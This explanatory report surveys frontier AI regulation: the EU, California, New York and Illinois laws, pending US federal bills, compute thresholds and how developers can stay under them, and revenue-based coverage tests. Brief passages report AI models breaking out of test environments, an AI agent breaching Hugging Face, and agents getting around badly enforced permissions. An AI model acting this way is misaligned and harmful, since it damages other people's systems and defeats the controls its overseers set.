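# Regulating frontier AI models and autonomous AI agents: what has been proposed and what it would cover

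## Frontier models, AI agents and the parts of a rule

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, bills and voluntary agreements that place special duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models. It has also begun to cover AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several steps and act on other computer systems, with little human direction at each step. The subject is only a few years old, and its politics have already reversed twice. In 2023 OpenAI publicly asked for licensing of powerful models, and the European Union hurried to rework its AI Act to include generative systems, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The US federal government later became more worried about overregulation and opposed states that tried to write such rules. Congress did not fully support this position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1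 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget package, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A year later members of both parties were drafting federal rules.

### Models and agents

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad mass of text, images or code, and that people can adapt to many uses. Examples include the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Training uses an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model is a file of those numbers.

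A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a list goes out of date within months because each developer keeps replacing its best model.

A statute can't easily define a frontier model as "the best at the moment", because a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. Legislators therefore use something measurable, most often the amount of computation used in training. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a set amount of training computation. The legal meaning of "frontier" can then diverge from the everyday one, because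 the best models change several times a year but the threshold stays the same unless someone has the power to change it.

A model by itself takes in text (or images, or sound) and produces more of the same. To make an agent, someone connects the model to a program called a harness, so an agent is usually not a separate kind of model. Sexton gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples, and notes that the model inside may or may not be a frontier model.

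Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why web orders have stopped and to fix the problem. The harness, which is ordinary software, sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools for reading the server's log, editing files and restarting the server. The model outputs a line of text requesting the log. The harness checks that the owner has allowed this, fetches the log and sends its contents back to the model as new input. The model might next output a request to edit a file. This loop can run a hundred times before the model outputs a message that orders are working again, and the owner may have seen none of the steps in between.

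What the agent can do therefore depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which together make up its authority. Without the tools for editing and restarting, the same model can only give the shop owner advice. If the harness has the shop's payment card, the agent can spend money. Replacing the model with a better one makes the agent more competent without changing what it is allowed to do, though a competent enough agent may find a way around a badly enforced permission. The model and harness are not always cleanly separated, since some companies train models specifically for tool use and sell the two as one product.

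This matters for law because one company may train the model, another may write the harness, and a third party, the shop owner, may set the permissions. A duty to test a model before release could include testing how it behaves with tools, so Sexton's conclusion that rules on models won't cover agentic systems is a little too strong. But such a duty does not cover the permissions, which somebody else chooses later. Legislators and researchers also disagree on how much independence makes a system an agent.

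### Five parts

Rules in this field run to dozens of pages, but it is possible to take any of them apart into five pieces. An invented rule of one sentence is enough to show them:

> A company that spends more than $200 million training an AI model must file the results of its safety tests with the national Technology Office 30 days before it offers the model to customers in the country.

The spending figure is the coverage test, the condition that decides who and what falls under the rule. The stage is when the rule applies, here 30 days before sale. The duty is to file test results. The Technology Office is the enforcing body. The territory is the country where the customers are, wherever the company is based.

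Every part of this reasonable-sounding rule has a gap. A company that trains an equally capable model for $190 million does not have to file. Nor, yet, does a company that spends $300 million but keeps the model in its own laboratories for a year, using it to write the code for a successor, because it has not offered the model to anyone. If a third company publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download free, lawyers could dispute whether the people who download them are customers. The rule does not cover a start-up that buys access to a covered model, builds it into a harness and connects it to a hospital's patient records, because the start-up has not trained a model. And when a developer does file alarming results, the Office can read them but cannot act on them, because the rule requires only that the developer file.

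Fixing one part of a rule leaves gaps in the others. Changing "offers the model to customers" to "first uses the model" would cover the company that used its model privately for a year, but it would not address the hospital case. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that one bill is stronger than another unless they know which part is stronger. A bill with severe duties and a narrow coverage test may constrain fewer companies than a mild bill that covers everybody.

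### Why only a few models

Most AI systems are tools such as spam filters, recommendation engines and translators, and existing law deals with them more or less well. Lawmakers who single out the frontier give several reasons. New abilities tend to appear there first, and developers cannot fully predict them. Sexton reports that by spring 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models were effective enough at cyber offense and defense that both companies limited access to selected organizations, to get security holes patched sooner. Frontier models also help build their successors, and this feedback loop shortens the time lawmakers have to react. Finally, one frontier model can underlie many products, so a rule on its developer reaches all of them.

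Announcing the outline of a federal bill in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her co-sponsor Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said more mildly that companies building the most powerful systems should show they have done their homework before those systems go into wide use. The best-known case of such hacking is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI models, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as "the breach behind the bill" for another proposal.

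Keeping the class small is also practical because few companies can afford to train such models, and those that can are able to pay for lawyers and auditors. In *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*, Rep. Scott Franklin's office commends the Frontier Act for letting startups and smaller innovators compete without unnecessary federal regulation.

If a rule covers too wide a class of models, small developers and university groups would have to produce paperwork about models that could not do serious damage, and an agency with a few dozen specialists would spend its time reading it. Sexton also worries that punitive oversight would push development elsewhere and give China momentum. These effects are hard to measure. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that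 overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no information about the effects of rules for a handful of frontier developers.

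If the class is drawn too narrowly, a model just outside it can still help with a cyberattack, and nobody would have to give the government a test result beforehand or a report afterwards. Much ordinary harm also comes from systems nowhere near the frontier. Sexton lists discrimination, deepfakes, non-consensual intimate images and scams. The harm from covering too little is easy to underrate because it may not appear for a long time, and then all at once, whereas the burdens of covering too much recur every year and companies complain about them promptly.

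A badly chosen test can be too broad and too narrow at the same time, covering a large, harmless model while missing a small, dangerous one.

### The instruments and where they stand

Only some of the texts under discussion are law. In May, Sexton named the European Union, California and New York as the places with frontier rules. By November, Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American requirements, had added Illinois and a narrower law in Connecticut. All US federal measures are either voluntary or still proposals. Some proposals are discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment and which have no formal standing. Others are introduced bills, which have a number and go to a committee, and most never get past that stage. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

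The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are easy to confuse because the same two people wrote both. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a broad framework on which they wanted comments before introducing a bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). One safety group objected the same day that it did too little (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill developed "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,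 describes the bill as the draft's fundamental pieces on their own. The law firm Crowell & Moring confuses the two in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which dates the FRONTIER Act to June, the month of the draft, whereas the legislative record at LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026) begins on 23 July.

The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and it went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Trahan has been rewriting it since then. She published a section-by-section summary of the revision on 19 November, and ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was not yet out. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim,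 Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Citations of "the FRONTIER Act" in December 2026 should therefore include a date.

Two different proposals use the name SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released draft text of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Mark Warner, also a Virginia Democrat, used the short name for a separate proposal in his July 2026 policy framework, which includes his AI AGENT Act.

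Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also written a bill. It circulated a draft among lawmakers, and Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In early November the bill was still an early, private draft, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate outline of possible legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That outline is a blog post, with no bill text yet.

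| Instrument | Sponsor or issuer | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Law, in force | Sexton |
| SB 53 | State of California | September 2025 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Tam |
| RAISE Act | State of New York | December 2025 | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Tam |
| SB 315 | State of Illinois | 2026 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Tam |
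| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft | Rep. Jay Obernolte's office |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | 23 July 2026 | Bill, pending in House committees | LegiScan |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Summary 19 November 2026 | Proposed revision, without Obernolte | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | Targeted News Service |
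| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Senate bill, just introduced | Targeted News Service |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I), Rep. Greg Casar (D) | September 2026 | Bill, introduced in both chambers | Crowell & Moring |
| AI AGENT Act | Warner | July 2026 | Draft proposal within a policy framework | Crowell & Moring |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Private draft; company has promised changes | Stanciuc |
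| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and six technology companies | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Tam |

The congressional elections of November 2026 improved the odds for the federal proposals in this table. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill still needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

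## Training compute as the test of coverage

Most of these laws and drafts rely on training compute, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. People often confuse it with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would correspond to the car's speed.

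The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations. American lawmakers have settled on 10^26, ten times as much.

### How to estimate it

A fair estimate needs only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change in light of the error takes about twice as many, another 4. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

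> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters in use. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, takes about as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 50 billion.

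Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German online magazine, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure. This estimate is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

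One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders often have to rely on methods like this. Heim (2024) notes in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that developers now publish training compute with their models less often than they used to, probably for competitive reasons, which leaves only estimates for models such as GPT-4.

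### The European line

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which Prighter reproduces, classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Evaluators establish high impact capabilities with technical tools and benchmarks. The Commission can decide on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

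Compute comes in as a shortcut to the first ground. Once a developer has used more than 10^25 operations in total, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities. (A much lower figure, 10^23, marks roughly where a model starts to count as general-purpose at all, and the duties there are lighter.)

A developer can contest the presumption. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and lets it argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, that in practice the developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a disappointing model could submit its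 poor test results. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission can reject its argument.

The compute threshold may matter more than the word "presumed" suggests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the Act's other terms are vague (it is hard to say whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would count as general-purpose) and that the Commission's AI Office has few people to evaluate models. A sharp cutoff is therefore the easiest test to apply.

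The Act also instructs the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons (ai-act-law.eu). A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act sets no date for a review and no formula for a new figure. Heim considers the reference to hardware misplaced, because a more efficient chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper without changing how capable a model they produce. More efficient chips do let more companies afford to train models above the threshold, however, which is a different reason to review it.

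### The American line

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with more compute than that and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order was meant for future models. In April 2024, Heim found no publicly known model above 10^26 and one that seemed to be above the biological threshold.

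President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but Maldonado finds its threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act draft. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for that number. The FRONTIER Act also uses a compute threshold.

New York's law originally had a second condition, that the compute cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which are small models that imitate a large one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The cost condition probably made little difference when legislators drafted it. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim assumed in 2024, and at the chip speed in the example above, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. As chips got cheaper, the condition would have begun to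 exempt models that the 10^26 threshold alone covers. Dropping the clause on distilled models was the larger change, because that clause was the only provision in the state laws aimed at a known way to stay under the threshold.

| Instrument | Line, in operations | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Notify the government, share test results | Revoked January 2025 |
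| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier model; strictest duties only for developers with large revenue | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, after the 2026 amendments | In effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Frontier model | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Frontier model | Discussion draft |

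### Which operations count

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad range of text. They leave out test runs and everything after pre-training, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for counting training compute, and the legal texts differ from the usual practice and from each other.

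The EU rule refers to the cumulative amount of training compute. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the head of the Act, this includes all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes). California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. New York and Illinois follow California's definition, so their counts should be the same. The 2023 order referred to the computing power used to train the model, without listing any steps.

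SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original.

These details have become more important as reinforcement learning has spread. In this method, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The law journal article describes the stages after pre-training as far less compute-intensive, but that assumption is less safe now that developers use long runs of reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Its model would be above California's threshold, although the usual published estimate would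 put it below.

Methods for counting training compute under the EU rules are still developing. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models, some of them on calculating compute and on thresholds for systemic risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, MLex news service).

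### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute begins with scaling laws. As developers increase compute, data and parameters in proportion, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a sum with one wrong digit as a failure. The article replies that getting the whole answer right is often what matters in real use. Either way, compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general capability but a poor guide to whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

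The other arguments are practical. A big training run takes tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft. It could not do this if coverage depended on a test of the finished model. Heim adds that compute is relatively easy to calculate, and that a cloud company can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or code. And because cost rises with compute, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a specific exemption.

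Heim also argues that compute is hard to game. A developer could lower its model's benchmark score without making the model much less capable, but training with fewer operations generally produces a worse model. He says this holds "for a given architecture and algorithm". Most ways around the threshold, however, involve changing one of those or starting from an existing model.

### How many models are above the lines

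According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, which projects that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months.

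All such counts depend on estimates for models whose developers publish nothing, and on which models the counter considers notable, but they are clearly rising. The compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the law journal article. At that rate it grows tenfold in about eighteen months, which is enough to go from the EU threshold to the American one.

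Maldonado objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred and impose costs on the developers of harmless ones. She has a point that such a broad category would no longer single out the few systems the rule was meant for. But it is easy to overstate the costs, because one company may account for a dozen of those models, and the state laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

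### Capable models below the line

More models cross the compute threshold each year, but it also gets easier to build a capable model that stays below it. The simplest reason is better algorithms. The law journal article cites research estimating that improvements in method are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. If that rate held, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 at the end of 2026, which is below even the European threshold. The rate is an average from past research and could easily be well off, but the error would have to be very large for 10^26 operations to indicate the same level of capability as in 2023.

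The leading companies are still covered, because they combine the better algorithms with larger budgets, which keeps their newest models far above the threshold. The models that fall below it are a few years behind the best. Missing them is tolerable if the law is meant to address abilities nobody has seen before. It matters more if the law is meant to address a fixed danger, such as practical help with a biological weapon, because a model with that ability is as dangerous in 2026 as it was when only the largest companies could build one.

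Distillation is another way to get a capable model with less training compute. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers to many questions, then trains a small "student" to reproduce them. By the formula, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of such text takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the American threshold. Under the EU's wording, the compute used to produce the text also counts. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a teacher the size of Llama 405B would use about 8.1 × 10^24 operations to write the text. That brings the total to about 8.6 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold of 10^25 but not by much. According to Maldonado, students inherit a lot of a teacher's behavior, though not necessarily all of it. Other methods, such as pruning, which removes the parameters that contribute least,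 have a similar effect.

A developer can also start from someone else's model. If one company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train an open-weight model, another can download it and specialize it with a hundredth as many. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists techniques for staying under a threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Three of them start from an existing model: fine-tuning it, reusing parts of it, and expanding it by adding parameters and continuing to train. The question of how much of the first company's compute should count toward the second company's total is part of the wider problem of changes made to a model after training.

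The fourth technique on the list gives a model more computation during inference, the stage when it answers. This can improve its results on hard problems without adding to its training compute. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or make many attempts and keep the best. A model the size of Llama 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If its operator has it make 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, the total is 4 × 10^18, or 5,000 times as many.

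Ansari writes that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. He offers this hundredfold saving as an illustration and reports no measurement to support it. Caputo made a related argument in January 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs. He thought the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. He was only partly right, because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is training, and both the EU and California count it. They don't count the computation the model uses when it answers.

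Legislators can't fix this by adding inference compute to the total. According to the law journal article, answering all of a popular model's users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did. A rule based on the combined total would mostly measure how many customers a model has. A sensible rule would have to be based on how much compute an operator can use on a single task, and the operator may be a different company from the developer.

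Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. All three base their duties on training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison is small, with only one binding law in force, and it includes no US state laws, though SB 53's definition also leaves out inference. It also slightly understates the EU's reach, because the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute. In a published reply giving guidance on AI agents, the Commission describes a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can be decisive.

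Most of Ansari's paper rates twenty ways of governing inference directly, such as monitoring how customers use a model. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and deliberate fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. The ratings are mainly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

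### Who checks the figure

Governments so far rely on developers' own reports of training compute, although outsiders could in principle verify it, as defenders of compute thresholds stress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had set up an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate, or that a company has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

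The easiest check would use cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These records don't cover a company's own data centers, and a customer can split a training run between providers. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would be harder to avoid. One estimate in Ansari's paper is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

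Lying about the compute used in a large training run would be risky, since many employees would know and outsiders can sometimes detect the lie from published parameter and token counts. But a developer near the threshold, at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, has to decide whether to count the compute used for an abandoned run or to generate synthetic data. With no agreed standard, it can decide in its own favor without lying.

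### The dispute over the EU threshold

The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, when legislators reworked the AI Act, which they had originally designed around particular uses of AI. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, calls the one-dimensional compute thresholds a significant shift from that approach. Complaints that the threshold was out of date began before the rules applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining it.

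According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. France is home to Mistral, the leading European developer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported revising the threshold, along with adding a rebuttal mechanism. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend a threshold of 10^26 and a periodic review. That threshold would match the American one, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer fall under the presumption.

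Whether to raise the threshold depends on whether one thinks it should track how many models exceed it or how capable those models are. So many models now pass 10^25 operations that the threshold no longer singles out the exceptional ones, which is an argument for raising it. But developers now get more capability from each operation. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as estimated, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would have needed about 1.6 × 10^26 three years earlier. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore exempt models considerably more capable than the ones legislators had in mind in 2023. Supporters of the higher figure can answer that the rest of the world has had time to learn about models of that strength and defend against them. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because companies can patch their software, but less so for biological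 weapons.

The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the compute threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could partly replace the threshold, as something to postpone. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one and enforcement was due to begin in August.

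The threshold apparently still stood at 10^25 in early December 2026. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, but they mainly give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are a different category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* does not list the threshold among the changes. The Commission's scientific panel, which advises on classifying general-purpose models, among other things, met on 23 November to discuss evaluations and several kinds of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold either.

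### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the test concede most of its faults. Heim calls a threshold a trigger for further scrutiny, which should not by itself determine what rules a model has to follow. The law journal article makes the same argument and recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested before California passed SB 53, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Even Ansari, who thinks training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, would keep it as a pre-screen.

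Maldonado would go further and have Congress direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU Act already does part of this by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day. But someone has to decide which models to evaluate, and a model can't be evaluated before it is trained, so a capability-based definition would probably still need a compute figure as its first step.

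The argument for using compute as a first filter is strongest where the law provides a second step. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is harmless, and the Commission can extend coverage to a harmful model below it. California's SB 53 allows neither and provides only for an annual review of its definitions. Until the legislature changes the law, a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside it, even if the danger is obvious. Harmless models above that threshold also stay covered, but the burden on their developers is modest as long as the duties are mostly about disclosure.

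## Company size and measured capability as tests of coverage

American lawmakers have added a test of company size to the test of training compute. Under California's SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as large and must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have the same two tiers. So did HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

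### Revenue and spending

Revenue is a convenient test for regulators because companies already calculate it, accountants check it, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance department. But it is a worse indicator of danger than compute, because it depends on how many customers a company has. For example, a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself earns no direct revenue from it.

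The draft Great American AI Act keeps the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, Roll Call reported. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company would also need more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. A start-up that has trained a model above 10^26 operations but has no revenue yet would have to report on the model to California, but would have no federal obligations under the draft. The lower threshold is presumably meant to spare small firms, but 10^26 operations cost about $125 million at 2024 prices, so a company it exempts may well have spent more than twice $50 million on a single training run.

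New York first tried to measure the cost of the training run itself, with the $100 million condition that its legislature dropped in March 2026. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar condition, described in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis on the website of the Institute for Law & AI. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold from 2027 on, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. If chips had become cheap enough that a dangerous model cost $90 million to train, the agency could not have covered that model by lowering the compute threshold.

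Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, but a developer can also qualify through its spending. In the company's "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026, as Baker Botts summarizes it, a developer of very large models is covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A spokesperson said that Anthropic's draft bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so the bill presumably uses the same test. A laboratory that develops such models would be covered if it sold nothing but spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research. AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue, since a company that uses AI to improve its search engine has to decide how much of its advertising income to attribute to AI. However, most companies big enough for this to matter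 probably spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so they would meet the spending test regardless.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also counts spending, but it requires revenue too. Over the past 36 months, a large frontier developer and its affiliates must have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Spending $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's figure.

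But a laboratory with rich investors and no customers stays out of both upper tiers, no matter how much it spends. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, a start-up reportedly worth $32 billion. If a company like that spent $3 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or join the bill's public register. Removing the revenue condition from the tier for large developers would be enough to fix this. Changing "and" to "or" would cover too many companies, because any frontier developer with $50 million in sales would then count as large.

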